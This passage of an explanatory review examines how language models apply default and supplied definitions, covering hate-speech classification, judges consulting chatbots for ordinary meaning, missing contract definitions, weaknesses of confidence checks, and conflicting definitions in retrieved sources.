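|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 84.8 | 76.7 | 80.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 78.6 | 75.1 | 81.7 |
| Flan-T5 XL | 72.2 | 76.0 | 76.3 |

No model scored highest with a collection's own definition on any of the three collections, even though each collection's labels follow its definition. This suggests that the models did not simply replace their defaults with the definition in the prompt. Llama did better on HateCheck with no definition. Melis and colleagues suspect that Llama had seen HateCheck during training, so that score may reflect memorization as much as a good default.

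The models also made different mistakes. Llama tended to flag harmless posts, and flagged more of them when given a definition. It wrongly flagged 94 per cent of the posts that mention hateful statements to condemn them. Mistral more often missed hate speech. When the definition explained that offensive content isn't always hate speech, Mistral's error rate on misleading but harmless posts fell from 35 to 23 per cent, but it missed more disguised hate speech. A definition in the prompt can change which posts a model flags, but the model may not apply every part of it as intended.

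Melis and colleagues infer that Mistral's default concept of hate speech is close to "offensive language", partly because the model got the same HateCheck score with no definition as with one that covered offensive language in general. This is a reasonable guess, but equal scores can come from different mistakes. Comparing the two sets of answers post by post would test this better.

All three models were small, and developers have since released much more capable ones. But "Model-Dependent Moderation" (Neil Fasching and Yphtach Lelkes, 2025) found that bigger systems also classify hate speech differently from one another. A website that switches moderation systems can therefore change what it treats as hate speech without changing its published policy.

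### When a judge wants the default

Some American judges see a model's default definition as useful evidence. When a law or contract doesn't define a word, US courts usually give the word its ordinary meaning, as the Supreme Court did with "vegetable" in *Nix v. Hedden*. A model's default gives a judge that ordinary meaning if it matches how most people use the word.

Judge Kevin Newsom of the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit tried this in a separate opinion in *James Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company* (2024). Snell had installed a ground-level trampoline in a client's garden, with a retaining wall and a decorative wooden edge. After a child was hurt on it and Snell was sued, he asked his insurer to defend him. His policy covered "landscaping" but didn't define the word. A lower court consulted dictionaries and decided the trampoline work was not landscaping.

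Newsom spent hours on the question. Dictionaries left him unsure whether landscaping had to involve plants or improve the look of the land. Photographs of the trampoline didn't look like landscaping to him, but he couldn't explain why and distrusted his gut feeling. One of his clerks then asked ChatGPT for the word's ordinary meaning. The answer defined landscaping as changes to an outdoor space "for aesthetic or practical purposes" and included paths, fences and water features as examples. When they asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline was landscaping, ChatGPT's answer was that it could be. Google's Bard gave a less definite answer. The court ruled against Snell for a different reason. In his insurance application, he had denied doing any work on recreational or playground equipment.

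Newsom makes a good case for consulting a chatbot to interpret a contract. A judge needs evidence of ordinary usage, and the traditional sources are weak. In *Nix*, the court relied mostly on what the judges already knew. A judge with several dictionaries can choose the definition that supports a preferred result, and seldom explains the choice. A proper survey would usually cost too much and take too long. Language models learn from hundreds of billions of words by people ranging from novelists to online commenters, hardly any of whom were trying to influence a lawsuit. Models can also take account of context and explain phrases that dictionaries don't list. Both sides can afford to use them, and a judge can publish the exact question and answer for others to check.

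The law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman had already argued in "Generative Interpretation" (2024) that courts could use models to estimate cheaply what the words of a contract mean. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) summarises part of their argument, which is that models don't have to be perfectly accurate, only harder to misuse than the alternatives. This is a fair standard. Newsom's proposal is also modest. He wants judges to consider models as a source of "additional datapoints" alongside dictionaries and other tools, as quoted in *The Judiciary, Generative AI, and Ordinary Meanings*, from the think tank AEI. Lawyers were still discussing the idea in 2026, when Colorado Lawyer's *The Plain and Ordinary Meaning of Insurance Contracts* considered whether courts could use models to interpret insurance policies.

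ChatGPT's answer in *Snell* may have added little evidence, however. Snell's lawyers had already quoted Wikipedia, which defines landscaping as "any activity that modifies the visible features of an area of land". ChatGPT called it the process of "altering the visible features of an area of land". The similarity could be a coincidence, but the model may well have paraphrased a source that one side had already given the court. Purushothama and colleagues think this problem is general, because a model that explains a word probably draws more on what people have written about its meaning, in dictionaries and online discussions, than on the many sentences in which people simply use it. If they are right, the large amount of ordinary text in the training data supports Newsom's argument less than it seems to.

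Newsom also discussed several drawbacks, summarised in *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (Corbo, 2026). Models can hallucinate, lawyers can keep rewording a question until they get the answer they want, and people who write little online have less influence on the training data. When Newsom asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "toboggan", it described only a sled, although in some parts of the United States the word also means a knitted cap. The default was right for most Americans, but a court relying on it to interpret a contract between two people from one of those regions could easily reach the wrong result.

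### Thirty answers about "physically restrained"

A few months later, Newsom repeated the exercise in *United States v. Deleon*. Deleon had pointed a gun at a cashier during a robbery. Federal sentencing guidelines call for a more severe sentence if the robber "physically restrained" someone. The Eleventh Circuit followed its earlier decisions, which treated keeping a victim in place with a gun as physical restraint. In a separate opinion, Judge Rosenbaum (2024) argued that those decisions were wrong because the gun had put no physical force on the cashier's body. She counted at least five other federal appeals courts that require more than pointing a gun and giving orders, and four that, like the Eleventh Circuit, don't require physical contact or confinement.

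Newsom agreed with Rosenbaum about the meaning. Since dictionaries don't define the whole phrase, he asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for its ordinary meaning ten times each, in a new conversation every time. The varied wording worried him at first, but he came to see it as an advantage, because thousands of people stopped in the street would also word their answers differently while sharing a common core. He found that all 30 answers had tangible force at their core, applied either by touching someone or with an object such as handcuffs.

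One weakness of Newsom's analogy is that ten answers from ChatGPT all come from the same model, whereas thousands of people in the street learned the phrase separately. Repeating the question shows how stable the model's default definition is, but gives little evidence of how many people share it. Asking three models is better than asking one, but their developers train them on much of the same web text, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent surveys.

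The common core also leaves some hard cases open. In one answer, Claude gave blocking a person's path as an example of physical restraint. In two of the cases Rosenbaum listed on the other side, the robbers had blocked a victim's way or the doors of a bank. A judge who accepted Claude's answer could still rule either way on those facts, a difficulty Hart called open texture.

The models' definition probably suited Newsom's purpose, since he wanted ordinary usage and not the case law. It would be a bad guide for a defendant in Florida, where the Eleventh Circuit's decisions apply. A defendant there who asked a chatbot whether pointing a gun at a cashier counts as "physically restraining" them, and got an answer based on that definition, could badly underestimate the sentence.

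### Nine ways to ask the same question

Purushothama and colleagues tested whether models give stable answers and whether those answers match what people think. They used 138 short scenarios based on real insurance policies, each describing a type of cover and a loss that may or may not fall within it. In one, a policy covers car accessories that are in or on the car, and an accident damages the driver's satellite navigation system. More than 1,300 Americans had judged the scenarios in an earlier study, giving an average of about 30 judgements per scenario.

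The researchers put each scenario to 15 models in nine ways. In the simplest version, they asked whether the ordinary meaning of the disputed word covered the loss, "yes or no". In others, they reversed this to "no or yes", asked whether the person was *not* covered, asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement, or offered two options in different orders. The facts stayed the same, so a model that interpreted the word consistently should have reached the same conclusion every time.

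That happened in only 9 of 2,070 combinations of model and scenario. Some models hardly responded to the facts. With the simplest wording, six of the 15 gave the same answer to at least 127 of the 138 scenarios, and three gave it to every one. Small changes in phrasing could also affect large models. When Purushothama and colleagues changed "John is covered" to "John is not covered" in the "do you agree" question, the share of scenarios in which Llama 70B found coverage changed by more than 40 percentage points. A lawyer could exploit this by trying different wordings and showing the judge only the most helpful answer.

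The figure of 9 in 2,070 understates how consistent the best model was. GPT-4 gave the same verdict on all nine wordings for only five of the 138 scenarios, but on at least seven of the nine for 125 of them. One wording asks whether the model *disagrees* that someone is *not* covered, which would confuse many people too. The earlier study asked people only one version of each question, so there is no human score to compare with the 9 in 2,070.

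Purushothama and colleagues also compared the models' answers with people's judgements. They used R-squared, which measures how much of the variation in human opinion across scenarios a model's probabilities can account for, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). GPT-4 came closest, with a score of 0.60 on the simplest wording. When the researchers used the human answers to choose the best cut-off for GPT-4's probabilities, the model predicted the majority's view in 83 per cent of the scenarios. Always answering "covered" would have been right in 61 per cent.

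An error in one case out of six is too many for a court that treats the model as an authority. If the model is only one piece of evidence among several, the acceptable error rate depends on how often judges get ordinary meaning wrong by themselves. Arbel and Hoffman's standard requires that comparison, but the study didn't measure judges' errors. The study is also less relevant to Newsom's preferred method, because its models decided cases, whereas in *Deleon* he asked only for a definition and applied it himself.

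The models were all old or small. They ranged from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-4 (2023), and the other 13 had at most 70 billion parameters. The researchers took each verdict from the probabilities of the answer's first word, so the models could not reason about the policy first. These results are therefore poor evidence about the models a judge could use in December 2026, which may well contradict themselves much less.

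If models answered more consistently, it would be harder to get a favourable answer by rewording the question, but that wouldn't show that a model's default definition is the ordinary one. In one scenario, an artist fills her bathtub with paint to dip her sculptures in, and the tub cracks and the paint damages her walls. Her policy covers "escape of water" from an "internal source, such as a burst pipe or faulty appliance". GPT-4 strongly favoured the view that the policy covered her, but only 17 per cent of people agreed. Purushothama and colleagues could detect that mistake because they had asked people the same question. Newsom's 30 answers about "physically restrained" were consistent with one another, but he had no survey to check them against.

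## Can a model tell that it lacks the definition it needs?

A default definition fails when a familiar word has a special meaning, as often happens in contracts, technical manuals and online communities. The special meaning is usually stated only once. A model that sees only a later passage lacks that definition, and in experiments so far it has often assumed the everyday meaning without any sign of doubt.

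Wu and Xiao's *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) reports the most direct of these experiments. One of the contracts it uses is a distribution agreement that defines "Trademarks" as only the trademarks and trade names in an attachment, Exhibit A. Another clause requires the distributor to tell the manufacturer about unauthorised use of the Trademarks. The distributor therefore doesn't have to report a shop that starts using a confusingly similar name that isn't in Exhibit A. Given only the reporting clause, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra wrongly answered that the distributor must report it, but the model answered correctly when also given the definition.

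The clause doesn't repeat the definition because its writer expected readers to have the whole contract. A model that gets the clause from a search program may not have the rest. In Wu and Xiao's retrieval tests on contracts, only 29 to 44 per cent of the sets of passages included the relevant definition. The capital T in "Trademarks" is a clue that the contract defines the term, since lawyers usually capitalise defined terms. A lawyer who saw only this clause couldn't say what the word covered, but would know to look for a definition.

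Researchers often classify errors by what they check the answer against. Wu and Xiao add a type for missing definitions. The examples in the last column are illustrations.

| Type of error | Answer checked against | Evidence in the model's input | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality error | Facts about the world | Not required | Giving Tokyo 52 million inhabitants |
| Faithfulness error | The text the model received | Present | Reading the reporting clause as making reports optional |
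| Knowledge conflict | The text the model received, which contradicts what it learned in training | Present | Using the everyday meaning of "Trademarks" with the definition in the prompt |
| Missing local definition | The whole document | Absent | Using the everyday meaning with only the reporting clause in the prompt |

A fact-checker who compared the answer only with the reporting clause would find nothing wrong. But the full contract rules out the everyday meaning, so by the earlier test the answer is both a factual and a definitional error.

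### Familiar words cause the most errors

Wu and Xiao used four sets of multiple-choice questions. For one set, they made up the vocabulary of a trading desk and a restaurant group to control what each word meant. Some terms were common words with new meanings, some were invented words, and the rest kept their usual meaning. The other questions came from a public collection of 510 commercial contracts, the glossaries of 35 Reddit communities, and the documentation of a decentralised exchange, which lets people trade cryptocurrency without a central operator. Wu and Xiao tested GPT-5.6-terra, GPT-6-astra and two versions of DeepSeek Flash, though not every model answered every set.

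The table shows how often two of the models were wrong on the same 456 questions about the made-up vocabulary, without definitions.

| Type of word | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GPT-6-astra |
|---|---|---|
| Common word with a new meaning | 44.2% | 36.5% |
| Invented word | 25.3% | 12.7% |
| Word with its usual meaning | 14.8% | 4.2% |

The invented words did not cause the most errors, so unfamiliarity was not the main problem. A familiar word can mislead the model because its everyday meaning may fit the passage well and still be wrong. An invented word has no everyday meaning, so the model has to work from the surrounding text.

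GPT-6-astra made fewer errors of every kind, but its advantage was smallest on the redefined words. It got those wrong nearly nine times as often as words with their usual meaning, while DeepSeek got them wrong three times as often. The ratio for GPT-6-astra is rough because it made only six errors on the usual-meaning words. Still, greater general ability seems to help less when the missing information is a private decision by the document's writer.

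The 44.2 per cent is also at the high end. A larger set of 761 questions had more about redefined words, and DeepSeek got 36 per cent of those wrong. None of these rates measures how often the problem occurs in ordinary use, because the questions were designed to test the meaning of particular terms. For contracts, Wu and Xiao estimate that GPT-5.6-terra would get 13.2 per cent of their 6,529 questions wrong without the definitions.

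### The model's own definition doesn't help

Asking DeepSeek V4 Flash to define its terms before answering barely improved its accuracy when Wu and Xiao tested it on the 761 questions. The model got 70 per cent right with no definition and 71 per cent after writing its own explanation without the source. It got 97 per cent right with the source's definition and 95 per cent with an explanation that another model had drafted from the source. Compared with giving no definition, the model's own explanations corrected 86 answers but made 79 right answers wrong, while the source's definitions corrected 209 and made 6 wrong.

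Some of the gain from the source's definition could come from matching words rather than understanding. On 456 of the questions, simply picking the option that shared the most words with the drafted explanation gave the expected answer 69 per cent of the time. Wu and Xiao therefore separately analysed 180 questions where word-matching didn't point to the expected answer with any of the definitions. On these, the source's definition still raised accuracy from 62 to 91 per cent, while the model's own definition lowered it to 54 per cent. Asking a model to define its terms may show the user its default definition, but it doesn't give the model the definition it lacks.

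Real contracts were harder. GPT-5.6-terra answered 1,500 contract questions and got 320 wrong without the definitions. Adding the definitions corrected 163 of those errors but made 83 correct answers wrong, so accuracy rose only from 79 to 84 per cent. A contract's definition often points to another part of the document. In one case the answer depended on an exhibit redacted from the public version, so no definition could have settled it.

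Wu and Xiao built a separate set of 671 contract questions around the definitions themselves. Supplying the contract's own wording raised accuracy on this set from 77 to 98 per cent, so models probably can follow legal definitions. Many of the remaining errors in the larger set may come from information elsewhere in the contract, or from bad questions.

The study's main weakness is bad questions, because models drafted most of the study's questions and answer keys. Wu and Xiao had two other models check 20 questions from each set against the sources. Both models supported the key for 18 of the made-up-vocabulary questions and 13 of the contract questions, but for only five about the exchange and three from Reddit. One author then reviewed 27 of the 80, mostly ones on which the checking models had disagreed, and judged 14 to be invalid or unsupported by the source. One of the 14 had only the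 letters A, B, C and D as its answer options. Removing the 14 hardly changed the results, but this is limited reassurance because nobody has reviewed most of the other keys.

The results for the made-up vocabulary are the most reliable. Once DeepSeek had the definition, it agreed with 97 per cent of the answer keys for that vocabulary, which would be surprising if many of them were wrong. The contract results are less reliable, and the Reddit and exchange results, which Wu and Xiao call exploratory, provide little evidence.

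### Why confidence checks miss these errors

If a model hesitated whenever it lacked a definition, a developer could have the system look one up only in those cases. A common way to detect hesitation is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed an influential version. They sample ten answers, group those with the same meaning, and calculate the entropy of the groups, which measures how widely the answers are spread:

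H = −Σ p log₂ p

In this formula, p is the share of answers in each group, and the sum runs over all the groups. Suppose six of a model's ten answers are that the distributor must report the similar name, and four are that it need not. The entropy is −(0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.4 log₂ 0.4), or about 0.97 bits. That is close to the maximum of 1 bit for two possible answers, so the check would flag the question. If all ten answers are that the distributor must report the name, the only group has a share of 1, and the entropy is zero because log₂ 1 is 0. Ten identical correct answers also have an entropy of zero, so the check can't distinguish a consistent misreading from a correct answer.

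Farquhar and colleagues designed their method for answers that are arbitrarily wrong. For example, a model might name the correct target of the cancer drug sotorasib on one attempt and a similar but incorrect one on the next. They state that the method doesn't help when a model is systematically wrong.

Missing definitions often produce systematic errors. Wu and Xiao call an error stable if the model gives the same wrong answer every time. DeepSeek V4 Flash answered the 761 questions with sampling randomness turned off and got 229 wrong. It then answered each question ten more times with randomness on, and in 93 of the 229 cases it repeated the original mistake all ten times. A majority vote of the ten answers still left 142 wrong. The vote failed to correct 65 per cent of the errors on redefined common words, compared with 43 per cent of those on words with their usual meaning.

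Wu and Xiao measure how well a warning signal works using AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen correct one, with a tie counting as half. An AUROC of 1 means that every wrong answer ranks above every correct one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Suppose the warning score is entropy, and two wrong answers have entropies of 0.97 and 0, while two correct answers both have an entropy of 0. The first wrong answer scores higher than both correct ones and the second ties with both, so the AUROC is (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.75. If both errors were stable, with an entropy of 0, every comparison would be a tie and the AUROC would be 0.5.

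The table gives the AUROC for DeepSeek V4 Flash on the 456 questions. Entropy ranks the answers in the same order as simple disagreement here, so it has the same AUROC.

| Warning signal | All words | Redefined common words | Invented words | Usual meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among ten answers | 0.616 | 0.557 | 0.641 | 0.603 |
| Low stated confidence | 0.617 | 0.463 | 0.715 | 0.644 |

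Both signals work worst on the redefined common words, which cause the most errors. Asking DeepSeek how confident it was gave no useful warning on these words. Its score of 0.463 is slightly worse than chance, but the difference is small enough to be random variation.

Disagreement does so badly on the larger set because 154 of the 229 errors had zero entropy. These were the 93 stable errors and another 61 where the first answer was wrong but all ten later answers agreed on the correct one. A zero-entropy error can at best tie with a correct answer, so even if entropy ranked the other 75 errors perfectly, its AUROC couldn't exceed (154 × 0.5 + 75) / 229, or about 0.66.

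Those 61 cases are strange because, with randomness off, a model picks its most probable answer, so ten random attempts should almost never all agree on a different one. Something else probably differed between the two runs, such as the prompt or the software. A check that compared the first answer with the later ten would have caught all 61, so repeated sampling is somewhat more useful than the AUROC implies. It would still have missed the 93 stable errors, which make up 41 per cent of all errors, or 55 per cent if the 61 odd cases are excluded.

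Confidence scores can still be useful. Wu and Xiao also tested Jev, a TypeSafe AI model that reports its confidence in each answer. The AUROC of its confidence scores on the made-up vocabulary was 0.64 without definitions and 0.82 with them. The definitions also changed which questions Jev got wrong, so the two AUROCs are based on different sets of errors. But the result fits the simple explanation that a model can judge an answer better when it has the information the answer depends on.

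Asking a second model may not help much either. DeepSeek also gave wrong answers to 78 per cent of the questions that GPT-6-astra got wrong, compared with the 29 per cent expected if their errors were unrelated. Factual errors seem to overlap less. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied trivia and science questions on which a model repeated the same mistake in 15 samples. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6 per cent of the questions that had produced such errors in Qwen2.5 14B. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Tan and colleagues counted only repetitions of the same wrong answer, while the 78 per cent includes any wrong answer to the same question. Still, it would make sense for factual errors to overlap less, because two models may well learn different false facts, whereas both learn the everyday meaning of "trademark".

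Tan and colleagues had more success with probes, small classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. A probe detected the consistent errors that Llama 3.1 8B made on science questions with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.46 for semantic entropy. Adding a probe of a second model raised the AUROC to 0.87. The same method would be worth trying on missing definitions, where Wu and Xiao did not use it.

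### Applying a definition that the prompt supplies

Models have become much better at following a definition, but noticing that one is missing is a different ability. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) included a task in which the model must give the first digit of π after π is redefined as 462. The right answer is 4, but larger models of the time tended to do worse than small ones, and the largest scored no better than chance. Wu and Xiao repeated the task in 2026 with 1,244 such items. GPT-5.6-terra followed the new meaning on 95.0 per cent of them and GPT-6-astra on 99.8 per cent, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so on only 63.0 per cent.

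Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, gave GPT-4 and three smaller models definitions of the labels they had to assign. In one task, the models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The researchers then swapped the definitions, so that "contradiction", for example, might be given the definition of "neutral". They scored the answers against the original labels with the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

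GPT-4 mostly kept using the labels in their usual sense when the correct definitions were swapped. Its score fell only from 0.83 to 0.74, whereas a model that followed every swapped definition perfectly would average about −0.2 with three equally common labels. Mohammadi and colleagues interpret such drops differently, as evidence that models generally give priority to the definitions in the prompt.

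Definitions were more useful in specialised tasks. GPT-4's score rose from 0.41 to 0.46 when it sorted posts about mental health into kinds of well-being, and from 0.33 to 0.36 on hate speech, but correct definitions lowered its score on the sentence task from 0.86 to 0.80. All four models are now old. Mohammadi and colleagues tested whether models follow right and wrong definitions, but they left out definitions that are valid but disputed, so they didn't test how models choose between competing ones.

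A model may also stop following a definition it has started to use. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) told Qwen2.5 14B to treat one word as if it were another, using 870 pairs of words. For example, "letter" stands for "mouse", and the model has to complete "The cat chased the tiny gray". The instruction raised the average probability of the substitute word from 0 to 59 per cent. But when a sentence such as "The mouse eats crumbs" came between the instruction and the sentence to be completed, the model went back to preferring the ordinary word. This could matter in a long contract, where a defined term may also appear in its everyday sense, though the study tested only one fairly small model on an artificial task.

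### Noticing that something is missing

When Mohammadi and colleagues gave GPT-4 badly wrong definitions for the sentence task, it sometimes pointed out the conflict and declined to answer. Those prompts contained a faulty definition it could object to, which a prompt with no definition doesn't provide.

Ejaz, Peña and Herbold compared the two situations more directly in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026). They took 4,618 definitions from an international standard for software vocabulary and made a false version of each by deleting a phrase or replacing words with related ones. Then they asked models whether each definition was correct. The last column of the table averages the other two, so a model that always gave the same answer would score 50.

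| Model | Correct definitions accepted | False definitions rejected | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.6% | 63.0% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.8% | 94.4% | 66% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.2% | 96.1% | 65% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 32.9% | 89.6% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.2% | 92.1% | 57% |
| GPT-5.2 without reasoning | 16.3% | 96.2% | 56% |

Most of the models also rejected most of the correct definitions, which makes the high rejection rates less impressive. The test's design may partly explain this. Ejaz and colleagues used a single prompt, and the version they print has a slot for the definition but none for the term. If they left the term out, the models had to guess what each definition was about, and could easily have rejected a correct one after guessing wrongly.

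Every model was better at detecting a replaced word than a missing phrase. Opus 4.6 rejected 83 per cent of the definitions with replaced words but only 48 per cent of those with a missing phrase. Of the 69 false definitions that all the models accepted, 62 had a phrase missing. Some of these are arguably still acceptable definitions, so Opus's score may understate its accuracy.

The models' explanations show how they can overlook a gap. The standard defines "standby redundancy" as the use of spare parts that stay inactive until a failure occurs "in a primary element". Ejaz and colleagues deleted those last four words. GPT-5.2 accepted the shortened version, but its explanation described the failure of the primary element, as if the words were still there. Its background knowledge filled this gap correctly, but a model that fills the gap in the same way with "Trademarks" misreads the contract.

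Asking a model about the word itself may work better than asking how confident it is in an answer. Wu and Xiao had a model judge whether each term had a special use in the material. In the made-up vocabulary, its judgements separated the redefined words from the ordinary ones almost perfectly (AUROC 0.98), but Wu and Xiao had designed the redefined words to differ sharply from normal usage. On the Reddit and exchange terms, the judgements were little or no help in predicting where a definition would correct errors.

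### From noticing to asking

A model that notices it lacks information may still answer. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, gave models questions that lacked a fact needed for the answer. The models declined to answer only 19 to 41 per cent of them. After training on such questions, one Qwen3 model recognised while reasoning that a fact was missing in 78 per cent of cases, but declined to answer in only 64 per cent. Further training made the model decide whether a question was answerable before trying to solve it, which almost eliminated the difference.

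Wu and Xiao's multiple-choice format made models pick an answer, so they couldn't observe whether a model would search the contract for a definition or ask the user for it. Other experiments suggest that models seldom ask unless told to. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), Qwen3.5-27B asked a question in response to at most 2 per cent of deliberately vague requests, while human annotators thought at least 96 per cent needed one. The annotators had an advantage because they saw the complete request beside the vague one. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users, GPT-6 Astra asked for clarification in 23 per cent of information tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 in 12 per cent. No other model exceeded 5 per cent.

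Models do much better when they are told to ask questions. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Be Forward-Deployed Engineers?*, told models to interview a simulated customer who had left out most of the requirements for a database tool. The best model recovered about 82 per cent of the missing requirements, and the average across 15 models was 60 per cent. The study didn't test missing definitions, but the result suggests that developers shouldn't rely on a model to hesitate when it lacks a definition. They could instruct it to look up every capitalised term in a contract before answering, which would at least catch "Trademarks".

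## What happens when retrieved documents use different definitions?

A search can return documents that each define a word clearly but differently. A model that answers from them has to work out why their figures differ. If the older figure is out of date, the model should give the newer one, but if the documents count different things, it may need to give both. Researchers have sorted conflicts between documents into types and proposed a response to each, but the best-known scheme has no type for conflicts caused by different definitions.

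### Five types of conflict

Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) introduced the scheme in *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*. They collected 458 queries from existing datasets, with an average of 9.2 search results each. Two annotators with linguistic expertise independently labelled each query and then resolved their disagreements, and a third reviewed the result.

| Type | Queries | Example | Expected response |
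|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | When did the Titanic set sail? ("April 1912" and "10 April 1912") | Answer directly, without suggesting doubt |
| Complementary information | 115 | Is public transport faster than driving in cities? (It depends on the city) | Combine the answers, without presenting them as a debate |
| Conflicting opinions or research outcomes | 115 | Is fasting beneficial for people with diabetes? | Describe the debate and summarise each side neutrally |
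| Outdated information | 62 | How many countries have recognised same-sex marriage? (35, 37 or 38) | Prefer the latest figure; mentioning older ones is optional |
| Misinformation | 5 | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? (One page gives the date it ended) | Ignore the wrong page and answer from reliable ones |

To tell complementary information from conflicting opinions, the annotators asked whether one person could reasonably agree with all the answers. They often needed more than the search engine's snippets to decide. For "When did Toyota first come?", the snippets give 1933, 1937 and 1955, which look contradictory until the full articles show that they refer to different events in the company's history. Cattan and colleagues therefore used a longer passage from each page. Even a longer passage can leave out the definition that explains a difference, as the contract tests in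 the previous section showed.

Cattan and colleagues chose queries that were likely to produce conflicts, so the counts don't show how common each type is in ordinary searches.

### Where a disagreement over definitions fits

The annotators could label a conflict "other" but never did, and Cattan and colleagues take this as a sign that their types are comprehensive. It shows that every query fitted a type, but not that all the queries within a type need the same explanation. The annotators labeled "Who has the biggest airport?" as complementary information, because King Fahd International in Saudi Arabia covers the most land and Atlanta's airport handles the most passengers. Those facts are fixed, and the answer depends on what "biggest" means. The query about public transport has the same label, but its answer depends on facts that vary from city to city.

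The right label can also depend on how one sees the dispute. For example, at least three labels are defensible if someone asks how many planets the solar system has and the search returns a 1990s encyclopedia entry that lists nine, a textbook page that gives eight, and the geologists' 2017 paper, whose definition gives about 110.

| Label | Why it seems to fit | Expected response |
|---|---|---|
| Complementary information | One person can accept both eight and 110 once the definitions are stated | Eight by the astronomers' definition, about 110 by the geologists' |
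| Conflicting opinions | Astronomers and geologists disagree about which definition is better | A neutral summary of each group's reasons |
| Outdated information | The pages have different dates, and the official count changed in 2006 | Eight, perhaps noting that older pages list nine |

The third label is the most likely to mislead, because it makes a change of definition look like a change in the count. A model that always used the newest page would do even worse, answering "about 110", which hardly anyone who asks this question expects. A model that classified 110 as simply false would treat the geologists' paper as misinformation and leave it out.

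The complementary response is probably best for most users, because it gives both figures and the reason they differ. But Cattan and colleagues ask only for a combined answer, and "eight or about 110" would arguably meet that standard without explaining the difference. Treating the conflict as a difference of opinion makes more sense for a word such as "torture", where people argue about which definition is right, or "open source", where a company may gain from a particular definition.

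*Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that is more useful for definitions. It calls a query ambiguous if its valid answers can't all be true under a single interpretation. Asking where the Colosseum is isn't ambiguous, because "Rome" and "Italy" are both true. "What is the capital of Georgia?" is ambiguous, because Tbilisi and Atlanta can't both be the capital of the same Georgia. The planet query is ambiguous too by this test, since no single definition of "planet" gives both eight and 110.

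Lee and colleagues labelled 4,703 queries in this way and built a detector called ARCHIVE, which first picks out badly formed queries. For the rest, it has a language model write up to ten answers, uses a second model to judge whether each pair of answers agrees or conflicts, and classifies the query from those judgments. ARCHIVE outperformed nine other methods. But like the repeated-sampling checks in the previous section, it will miss a difference in definitions if the first model always uses the same one. Lee and colleagues reduce this risk by giving the model a relevant document when they have one, which helps if the document mentions the other definition.

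### Can models identify the type?

Cattan and colleagues gave five models the queries, the search results and a description of each type. The models chose the right type for 53.1 to 65.3 per cent of the queries, with Gemini 2.5 Flash doing best.

They then had models answer the queries, and used another model to judge whether each response followed the expected behaviour for its type. When the prompt didn't mention types, 59 to 68 per cent of responses followed it. Having the model predict the type in a separate step before answering raised the average by 9 points. Having it predict the type and answer in one step raised the average by 5.5 points according to the paper, although the figures in its results table give an average gain of nearly 7. Telling the model the true type raised the average by 24 points. Some of that gain is unsurprising, because the prompt named the type that the judge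 used to mark the response.

The table shows the results by type for Gemini 2.5 Flash with extended reasoning.

| Type | Types not mentioned | Type predicted first | True type given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 78.4% | 74.7% | 90.1% |
| Complementary information | 83.3% | 83.3% | 94.7% |
| Conflicting opinions | 36.2% | 73.3% | 87.9% |
| Outdated information or misinformation | 74.2% | 75.8% | 80.3% |

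Nearly all the gain from predicting the type came from queries with conflicting opinions. There was no gain on queries with complementary information, the type that would include most disagreements like the airport one. When the model failed on those queries, it usually gave only one of the correct answers, like a model that answers "Tokyo" without mentioning Jakarta.

In *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (October 2026), Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues tested whether cheaper systems could identify the type of conflict. They used 11 decision models, which give a probability for each of a fixed set of options instead of writing text. Two were versions of Jev, which also appeared in the previous section. On 406 of the queries, the decision models were right 50 to 67 per cent of the time, compared with 61.3 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 70 per cent for the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash.

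Ten of the 11 therefore did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash or better, at a quarter of its cost or less. When Khatri and colleagues sent Gemini 3.8 Flash the quarter of queries that each decision model was least confident about, eight of the 11 combinations were statistically indistinguishable from Gemini 3.8 Flash alone, though a test of this size could miss a loss of a few points. So a developer may not need a language model for most of this work. But even the best system was wrong on three queries in ten, and greater accuracy wouldn't add the missing type.

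Khatri and colleagues also found that removing every date from the search results made no significant difference to any decision model's accuracy. They think the models recognise outdated pages from conflicting values and from phrases such as "as of". Changing a definition can easily produce both. For example, the UN's two reports give very different populations for Jakarta, each with a year. A classifier that relies on these cues might well label the older report outdated, though Khatri and colleagues didn't test this.

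How to label a definitional disagreement depends on whether all the answers could be correct, a question Jev had trouble with. One version was almost as likely to say yes for contested topics as for complementary information. When Khatri and colleagues asked that question before one about opinions, Jev labelled 89 of 102 conflicts of opinion as complementary. It did much better when it chose directly among the five types.

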